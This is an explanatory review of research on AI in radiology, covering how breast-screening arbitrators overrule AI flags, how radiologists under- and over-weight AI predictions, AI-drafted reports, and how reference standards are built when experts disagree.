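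Using AI cut human readings by 46%, after allowing for the women whose mammograms the software could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, they more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the net saving in time was 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

### The correct detections that arbitrators overruled

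The arbitrators dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

These figures make the arbitrators' overall approach look reasonable. Recalling all 2,400 dismissed women would have meant about 25 false alarms for each woman with cancer, compared with about 18 for a human second reader in England. But 3.9% of the dismissed women had cancer, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study, so women flagged by the AI were still more likely to have cancer even after the arbitrators had rejected the flag.

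It is also unclear how many of the 93 would have benefited from a recall. Expert readers had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of them. The AI had boxed the cancer correctly in 44 cases, though in 20 of those it also boxed other areas. In four women with more than one cancer, it located one and missed another. In the remaining 36 cases it had not located the cancer, so the arbitrators may have been right to dismiss what the AI showed them, even though the women had cancer.

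Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists classified 17% as clear misses and 41% as showing nothing.

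Warren and colleagues identify several likely reasons for the overrides. The AI drew more misplaced boxes on these 93 cases (1.27 per case) than on cancers in general (0.52), which may have made its correct boxes less convincing. It also did not use earlier mammograms, though 75% of the women in these cases had one. If an earlier mammogram shows that a shadow has not changed in three years, an arbitrator has a good reason to dismiss it. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and after the study most said they only "somewhat trusted" it.

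Writing for Google, Xi and Golden (2026) call for research on building experts' trust and making AI results easier to explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Better explanations could help in cases where the AI's box was correct. More trust without more accurate boxes could bring back many of the false alarms that arbitration removed, and it would not have shown anyone where to look in the 36 cases with no correct box.

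Reviewers dismissed most AI flags in live screening too. In Scotland, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested AI as an additional reader. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. A stricter threshold would have required 896 reviews and still flagged 10 of the 11 women with cancer. These figures don't show how many of the other 1,290 women will later be diagnosed with cancer.

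### A threshold set on old images

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google system live at 12 London screening sites, without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from about 2016. When they switched it on in late 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service, within their target of no more than two percentage points above the first reader's rate. At the other service, it fell only to 10%, more than five points above the first reader's rate. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, notes that the AI's recall rate stayed above the human rate after the change.

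The system distinguished cancers found at screening from normal mammograms as well in live use as it had in the older images, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both. But newer mammography machines seem to have shifted its scores upward, so the same threshold flagged more women. In the older data, the system's recall rate was already 10.9% on one newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% on the model it replaced.

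The researchers adjusted the thresholds by recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. A recall rate is available within days, but it doesn't measure how many cancers a stricter threshold will miss. Kelly's group estimates that measuring sensitivity reasonably precisely in any one group of women requires 150–200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000–15,000 examinations. The two services found only 73 cancers during the whole deployment.

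### How long an override can look right

Radiologists usually learn within weeks whether an AI flag they accepted was a false alarm, but they may wait years to learn that a flag they dismissed was correct. If they adjust their trust in the AI using only the early results, they may never see evidence that they should have trusted it more.

At arbitration, the 93 mistaken dismissals in the London study would have looked no different from the 2,307 correct ones. More than half of the 93 cancers were found only at the next screening, about three years later. An audit after one year would have counted nearly all of the dismissals as successes. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whom the AI placed in its extra-high-risk group, although they were instructed to recall all but obvious false alarms. This kept false alarms low, but judging each of those decisions also requires the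 women's later history.

By the time that history is available, the programme may be using different software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share barely changed for interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Testing the update only on cancers the programme's radiologists had found would show a clear improvement, even though the new version was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed.

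An independent test, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), could reveal some of the arbitrators' mistakes in weeks instead of years. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women with normal mammogram readings whom AI considered high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" found in those who did not. A screening programme could offer such scans to a random sample of women whose AI flags its arbitrators had dismissed. If these women resembled those in the London study, about 19 in a sample of 500 would be diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The scans would miss any tumours that had not yet developed.

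## What readers do with an AI opinion they can see

Radiologists have worked with visible computer opinions since 1998, when American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography. The radiologist read the mammogram unaided, then turned on the software's marks and looked again at each marked spot. Freer and Ulissey reported in 2001 that, among 12,860 women at a community breast centre, the second look raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. But they compared each radiologist's first and second looks, so they could not tell whether radiologists searched less carefully the first time because they knew the marks were coming.

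Larger American studies compared mammograms read with and without CAD and found no gain in accuracy. Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities. The facilities that adopted CAD raised more false alarms and did more biopsies, with no clear rise in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 mammograms and found that sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was almost equal. Modern AI is much more accurate than that software, but readers still have to combine its opinion with their own.

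### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists use an AI's opinion. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals and the rest from a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past Stanford patients.

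Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each finding based only on the image.

For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and centre of the chest. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai provided the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

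Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from different patients under each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without AI and then with it. For the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI's prediction.

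On its own, the AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. It did not significantly reduce their average error, measured as the distance from the panel's answer, whereas clinical history reduced that error by 4%. Seeing the predictions also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

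The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a probability near zero, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It helped them on X-rays they would have been unsure about and harmed them on those where they would have been confident the finding was absent. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, with more of it, so the radiologists must have been making some systematic mistake.

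### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Before seeing the AI's prediction, a radiologist has some odds in mind that a finding is present. The prediction should multiply those odds by a factor that reflects how strong the new evidence is. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

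A radiologist who reasons correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and uses a factor that counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. *Automation bias* means giving an AI opinion too much weight (*b* greater than *d*), and *automation neglect* means giving it too little (*b* less than *d*). In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's opinion about a quarter of full weight and their own nearly full weight. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4 (4 to the power 0.26).

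Automation neglect alone can't explain why AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who only underreacts to the AI still moves in the right direction and gets part of the benefit. The researchers therefore tested whether radiologists also make the mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both come from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a hazy patch that multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, would also multiply them by 4.

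| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the X-ray | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After the radiologist's own reading | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| After the AI's prediction, if the two signals are independent | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| After the AI's prediction, if both carry the same information | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Radiologist using the estimated weights | about 6 to 9 | 41% |

If the AI has responded only to the same patch, its agreement adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 31%. Treating it as independent evidence would raise the figure to 64%. A radiologist with the estimated weights reaches about 41%, which is too low if the signals are independent and too high if they are duplicates. The same radiologist can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still overreact when it repeats what they have already seen.

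Ignoring the overlap can also move a radiologist's confidence in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 30% for a finding that only 10% of patients have. Taken alone, this is evidence that the finding is present, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap becomes more confident. But if the AI usually gives 60% to X-rays with a patch as obvious as the one the radiologist has noticed, the 30% should make the radiologist less confident.

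Agarwal and colleagues checked for this pattern. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist in the wrong direction, and there AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where overshooting was possible, AI increased the error by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects almost cancel. A model with automation neglect but no double counting wrongly predicted an improvement in all three groups.

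The researchers leave open whether radiologists reason badly about probabilities or misunderstand what information the AI has. Beliefs about the AI probably contribute. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, suggests that people give AI more weight when they think it is more accurate. But only 16% of the radiologists surveyed after Agarwal's experiment thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust can't be the whole explanation.

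### Why the model keeps people and AI apart

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They based the choice on that prediction, weighing the expected harm from errors against the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a miss.

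Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was confident that a finding was absent, but the AI alone did better still and cost nothing. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone did better than the AI, and they did worse if they saw its prediction. An assisted radiologist is therefore the best choice in few cases.

For airspace opacity, the rule assigns almost every case to the AI if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The version of the rule that minimises errors also saves about $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

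The separation depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence. Without those mistakes, many more cases would go to assisted radiologists under the model. Some would still go to the AI because a radiologist's opinion would not change the decision, including 21% of cases when a miss costs $10,000. Training that corrected the double counting could therefore reverse the recommendation. People face a similar choice when they decide which verdicts an automated judge may issue without human review.

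The calculation also covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist must report on the whole image. If someone has to open the X-ray anyway to look for a broken rib, letting the AI decide whether there is an opacity saves little time. The rule might also lead radiologists to expect more disease and lower their thresholds for reporting it, if they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

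### How far the result extends

CheXpert dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their findings in 2023. Some tests of other systems have had better results. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, twelve physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. Their average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with the product. The group included trainees and lung physicians as well as qualified radiologists, so it differed from Agarwal's.

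Two other studies are harder to interpret because every reader worked without AI first. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists scored an average of 597 on their first 50 X-rays and 619 on the next 50, which they read with AI and in 41% less time. Practice or an easier second set could account for some of both gains. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 181 of 240 cases without an AI assistant and 188 with one, a difference that chance could explain.

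Given these results, AI assistance is probably not useless in general. A more accurate model would mislead radiologists less often, but it would also do better on its own, so greater accuracy does not necessarily favour assistance over separation. A better argument for assistance would be evidence that radiologists can learn which of the AI's opinions give them new information.

The reference standard is a more serious limitation. "Accuracy" in the experiment means agreement with five specialists who looked at the same X-rays. If the AI correctly detected something that radiologists tend to overlook, a participant who took its advice would be scored as wrong. The specialists had also seen the clinical history, so part of the benefit of showing participants that history may come from giving them the same information as the panel. The main results held when the researchers used other participants'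 readings as the reference, and when they kept only cases on which the panel's answer was clear. Contested cases are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but both checks still use radiologists' readings as the reference.

Participants also had little time to learn the tool. They read instructions, watched a video, looked at 50 X-rays alongside the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before. The researchers randomly offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Months of use with feedback might help, but radiologists would need to learn how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. In breast screening, that feedback can take years to arrive.

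### Which radiologists gain

An average effect near zero could mean that AI did little for anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and harmed others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences among 140 radiologists across 15 findings. *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024) confirms that the data come from Agarwal's experiment, so the study is a closer look at many of the same radiologists, not a replication.

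On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point improvement to a 1.3-point deterioration. For the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from a 5.6-point improvement to an 8.9-point deterioration. Some of that spread is noise, since each radiologist read a limited number of cases. After a statistical correction for this, the half who benefited more still improved by an average of 0.5 points, while the other half got worse by 0.4.

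Years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and skill did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit. A simple analysis of these data makes the radiologists with the worst unaided scores appear to benefit most, but this is regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without help. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, and the clear relationship disappeared. The best radiologists without AI generally remained the best with it.

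Knowing one's own limits may matter more. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, compared average confidence with accuracy for each of the 227 radiologists. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy improved more with AI. This makes sense, because a radiologist overconfident in a wrong reading has little reason to reconsider it. Among radiologists with a similar gap, the less accurate ones also improved more. Regression to the mean is a concern here too, though, because Martin measured accuracy from unaided readings.

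AI may change how well readers' confidence matches their accuracy. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists with a model's support were more confident when right and less confident when wrong than without it. By the paper's combined measure, two of the 11 radiologists were well calibrated without the model and eight were with it. When the model worked alone, its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, since it gave all its wrong answers the maximum score of 10 out of 10.

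A hospital can't safely use seniority to decide who should see AI predictions. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without the tool on cases like those the hospital sees. That is sensible, but the tool's effect on each radiologist is small enough that a short test could easily be wrong about who should see the predictions.

### When the AI is wrong or silent

The size of the AI's error predicted its effect on radiologists' accuracy much better than anything about the radiologist. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their average error rose by 17 points. Errors that large were rare, affecting 371 readings compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group, but radiologists often failed to recognise them.

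Wrong advice from an AI system can make radiologists much less accurate, even experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram and told them that it came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

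This looks more like automation bias than the automation neglect in Agarwal's experiment. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference, since adopting a suggested category is easier than working out how far a probability of 40% should move one's own estimate. Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions here, but in Yu's data it did not predict how much radiologists benefited from AI overall. Both findings could be true if experienced radiologists are more likely to resist advice, whether good or bad.

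An AI system can also mislead by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose cases on which a commercial product had made real mistakes, including 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

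Readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also made slightly fewer fixations (stops of the gaze) on these mammograms, 0.44 per second, down from 0.47. This small change in eye movement is unlikely to account for the whole drop in sensitivity. The absence of AI marks may have made readers more willing to dismiss things they had seen.

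However, the readers' specificity on the AI's false alarms rose from 21% to 39% between the two rounds, even though the software had marked these mammograms as suspicious. Following the marks would have lowered specificity, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. In the two-curve model, the improvement corresponds to raising the decision threshold by about half a standard deviation. The same shift would lower sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 51%. If so, the absence of marks would explain only the remaining 12 points of the drop in sensitivity. With ten readers, 14 missed cancers and a fixed order, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

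This loss must also be weighed against the cancers that AI helps readers find. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those 10 falls from 71% to 39%. Readers then miss about three more cancers. To make up for this, the AI's marks would have to raise sensitivity for the other 90 by about four percentage points, which seems achievable given the higher detection rate in the Swedish screening trial. But most of these additional misses would go unnoticed at first, because neither the reader nor the software would have flagged anything.

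Lehman and colleagues found a similar danger with the older CAD software. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. For chest X-rays, Yu and colleagues found that when AI probabilities were too low, they did less harm overall than when they were too high by the same amount, and sometimes helped. Their measure averages errors over 15 findings, so it can improve even if readers miss a serious finding in more of the few patients who have one. A supervisor worried about missed disease would need to count those misses separately.

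### Editing a report that AI has drafted

A draft report written by AI gives the radiologist a complete set of statements to accept, change or delete. A radiologist who does nothing leaves the AI's opinion in place, so drafts could reduce automation neglect and increase automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion about separating people and AI may not hold for generative AI.

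Northwestern Medicine in Illinois has used AI-drafted X-ray reports in routine care. *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) quotes Samir Abboud, a radiologist there, as saying that the tool had "doubled our efficiency", though this is one user's impression. The hospital compared reports written using the tool with a baseline set written without it, matched by type of X-ray, but did not assign cases at random.

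The largest recent comparison is a study of First Read, an experimental Aidoc product that drafts reports from chest X-rays and CT scans. Aidoc says the product is designed to reduce the time radiologists spend on interpretation and reporting. The company ran the study itself and announced the results on November 30, 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 20,000 cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts.

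| | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

For CT, this amounts to one fewer significant discrepancy in every 50 reports, a large gain if the drafts caused it. It isn't clear whether Aidoc assigned cases to the two groups at random. If radiologists or hospitals chose when to use First Read, one group may have had harder scans or less skilled radiologists. Discrepancy rates depend heavily on which patients are scanned, as in the British audit of emergency CT, so a modest difference in the mix of patients could produce much of the gap between 2.4% and 4.4%.

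Blinding the reviewers was a strength because it limited any bias for or against AI. But the reviewers rated reports that were already written, on a scale adapted from RADPEER, an American system in which radiologists score their agreement with a colleague's report. If a fluent draft led the first radiologist to overlook something, the finished report might lead the reviewer to overlook it too, and the case would count as agreement.

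Planting errors in drafts would test this directly, because researchers would know what the radiologist ought to correct. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes such a pilot with three readers. In half of the cases, the researchers used GPT-4 to add one to three errors to the draft, such as a false or omitted finding. The software highlighted every statement that described an abnormality, whether or not it was correct. This could draw a reader's attention to a false finding but not to an omitted one, which has no text to highlight. In a larger trial, researchers could randomly assign scans to AI drafts or ordinary reporting, plant both kinds of error in some of the drafts, and have the reviewers read each scan before they see its report.

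## Setting a reference answer when experts disagree

Researchers who plant an error in a draft report know the correction. For an ordinary chest X-ray with no biopsy or later scan, they must build the reference answer from radiologists' readings, and how they do this affects how accurate a model appears. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study of breast tissue in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the expert panel. The paper also notes that the preferred term in reporting guidance is now "reference standard" rather than "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain.

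### Five answers from the same three readings

Suppose three radiologists look for a fracture on an X-ray. The first, who is right 95% of the time, says there is one. The other two, who are each right 65% of the time, say there isn't.

| Method | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| One expert | Yes or no, depending on which radiologist the researchers chose |
| Majority vote | No |
| Discussion until agreement | Probably yes, if the first radiologist can point to a break the others overlooked |
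| Weighting by accuracy | Yes, with a probability of about 85% |
| Keeping the spread of opinions | One in three said yes |

Using one expert is cheap, but a model trained on that person's labels learns that person's version of the standard, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, but it treats all readers as equally good and counts a 2–1 vote the same as a unanimous one. An adjudicator can break ties, but Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the adjudicator's label is one more expert opinion, which might change with a different adjudicator.

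Recording every reader's opinion preserves the disagreement, but the share of readers who report a finding is not the probability that it is present. If only one radiologist in three notices a subtle fracture, the bone may well be broken.

### What discussion changes

The two panels in the study by Duggan and colleagues discussed their disagreements anonymously through written comments online. Two rounds of discussion settled 88% of the disagreements. That figure alone is weak evidence that the answers were good, because people who are trying to agree usually do. A better test is whether a separate panel reaches the same answer.

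The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. In the "any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least one of a panel's three radiologists reported it.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, any reader | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
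| Hazy patch (airspace opacity) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting improved agreement for every finding. Discussion then clearly improved agreement on fractures and edema but made little difference for most other findings. For fractures, counting one as present if any reader reported it worked as well as discussion and took much less effort. For nodules, discussion made agreement slightly worse because the second panel tended to settle on "hedge" where it might have said "absent", and the analysis counted hedges as "present".

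Discussion also changed how many findings the panels reported. In the first panel, the number of positive images fell by 6% for edema and rose by 8–66% for the other findings. After discussion, the second panel still reported every finding except fracture more often than the first, with 25 to 66 more positive images per finding. On one X-ray, the panels discussed a possible pneumothorax and came to opposite conclusions. Whether a model's answer on that image was marked correct would depend on which panel set the reference answer, and there was no CT scan to show which panel was mistaken.

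### Weighting readers by their accuracy

A weighted vote needs to know how accurate each reader is, which seems to require the right answers in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, adapted the idea to radiologists. For a yes-or-no finding, it works like this:

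1. For each image, take the share of readers who said yes as a provisional probability that the finding is present.
2. Grade each reader against these provisional answers. To estimate a reader's sensitivity, add up the probabilities of the images the reader called abnormal and divide by the sum for all images. Do the same for specificity, using the probabilities that images are normal. The average probability across all images is the estimate of how common the finding is.
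3. Recalculate the probability for each image, giving more weight to readers with better grades.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The fracture example shows the calculation in step 3. The image starts at 33%, since one reader in three said yes. Suppose that the method has worked out the readers' accuracies correctly, and that a fracture is as likely as not before anyone looks. If there is a fracture, the chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.116. If there isn't, it is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.021. The probability of a fracture is therefore

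0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021) ≈ 85%.

It would take five of the weaker readers, all saying no, to outvote the stronger one.

The method can estimate accuracy without an answer key because more accurate readers tend to agree with other readers more often. If the three radiologists make independent errors, the first will agree with each of the others on 63.5% of images, while the other two will agree with each other on only 54.5%. Those percentages are enough to recover the first radiologist's accuracy of 95% and the other two's accuracy of 65%, provided most readers do better than chance.

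Raykar and colleagues tested a version that also used measurements from the images. On biopsy-proven mammography data with simulated readers (one expert and seven novices), the estimated answers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for majority voting. But the simulated readers made independent errors, as the method assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 biopsied lesions on breast MRI, the area was 0.944 for the estimated answers and 0.937 for majority voting. That gain is very small, although weighting would have little to improve if the four radiologists were similarly skilled.

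### When readers share their mistakes

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that independence between readers "is not true in general", since almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer. Readers can also make the same mistakes, which does more damage.

Suppose that the two weaker radiologists trained together and overlook the same kinds of fracture. Each is still right 65% of the time, but they now agree with each other on 80% of images instead of 54.5%. The correlation between their errors is then 0.56, not far above the 0.46 estimated earlier for missed cancers in English breast screening. If half the images show a fracture and each reader is equally accurate on both kinds of image, the Dawid–Skene method goes badly wrong:

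| | True value | Estimate assuming independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first radiologist | 95% | 67% |
| Accuracy of each of the others | 65% | 89% |
| Probability of a fracture in the example | 90% | 3% |

The method counts the two radiologists' agreement as evidence of skill, so it gives more weight to their answers and less to the expert's. The wrong estimates also fit the pattern of the three readers' answers perfectly, so having the same people read more images would not expose the problem. A simple majority vote would also have given the wrong answer here, but it would not have attached a figure of 97% to it.

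Statisticians have models that allow for dependence. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the analyst needs to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from knowledge of how they work. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual models as difficult to implement, and tests an alternative on simulated data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes another extension, which includes a difficulty for each image as well as an ability for each reader. This can account for agreement on easy images, but not for agreement between two readers who learned the same wrong rule.

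The most direct safeguard is to include some images with biopsy or CT results and measure the accuracy of all readers, including any AI models, on those images.

### Why a perfect model can score 90%

Suppose a reference standard labels 1,000 images yes or no and gets 900 right. When scored against those labels, a perfect model would get 90% because it would disagree with the 100 wrong ones, while a model that copied every label would get 100% despite being right only 90% of the time.

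Two equally accurate models can also get very different scores. Suppose each is wrong on 60 images. A model scores 96% if the reference is also wrong on all 60, but 84% if the reference is right on all 60. A model trained on labels from the same radiologists, or from others with similar habits, is likely to score higher. A score above 90% would then partly measure how well the model imitates those radiologists.

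Disagreement also makes weak and strong readers harder to tell apart. Elangovan and colleagues model an additional expert as someone who picks the majority's answer as often as the panel members did. On images that split a five-person panel 3–2, this expert should score 60%, only ten points above a coin toss. They tested this on 500 Stanford chest X-rays, with five radiologists as the panel and three others as the additional experts. Across the findings, the three averaged 63% on the 3–2 images and 95% on the unanimous ones.

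They also tested several AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the accuracy for one of the findings, "support devices" such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models look almost as good as radiologists on the most disputed images but are 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. The paper also highlights a large gap for enlarged hearts on unanimous images, but that result is much less reliable because only about six of those 162 X-rays were positive.

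Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is a good way to find out whether a model is competent, but it can't show whether the model handles contested cases well. Even a unanimous panel may have missed something.

### A benchmark built from AI-suggested labels

*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a set of 200 chest X-rays for testing AI models. To speed up the labelling, GPT-4o extracted abnormal findings from the original radiology reports, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then reviewed 1,000 X-rays, with three assigned to each. They saw the image and the suggested labels, but not the report or their colleagues' votes, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly"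 or "disagree".

The majority of radiologists disagreed with the suggested labels in 61.9% of cases. The radiologists had not used "agree mostly" and "disagree" consistently, so the researchers counted both as disagreement. One doubtful label out of three or four could therefore be enough to count as disagreement, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the AI labels were wrong. The votes also don't show whether the mistake came from the software or from the radiologist who wrote the original report.

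Kappa between individual radiologists and the majority was 0.62, which Wei and colleagues call substantial agreement. But each majority included the radiologist's own vote, which raises kappa. Three people voting at random, at rates that produced the same share of majority disagreements, would have a kappa of about 0.49 with their own majority. By a rough calculation, a kappa of 0.62 with the majority means the three radiologists split on more than half of the X-rays, and kappa between any two of them was only about 0.25.

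Agreement on individual findings was higher, with a kappa of 0.48 for airspace opacity and about 0.74 to 0.81 for most others. These figures have the same problem, and some of the agreement may have come from the radiologists starting with the same suggested list.

Only X-rays with at least two "agree all" votes could enter the benchmark, which excluded every X-ray on which most of the radiologists wanted to change the labels. The researchers chose 200 of the remaining 381, favouring rarer findings and images with several findings. Excluding the disputed images makes the answers more dependable, but a high score on the benchmark would be weak evidence of how well a model performs on those images. The dataset records whether two or all three radiologists agreed, so anyone testing a model can score the two groups separately.

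### Scoring against an uncertain answer

Researchers can also keep the disputed images and build the uncertainty into the score. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) did this for photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. Several dermatologists ranked the likely conditions for each case. The researchers used a statistical model to generate many plausible versions of the truth from these rankings, then scored each AI system against all of them rather than against a single merged answer.

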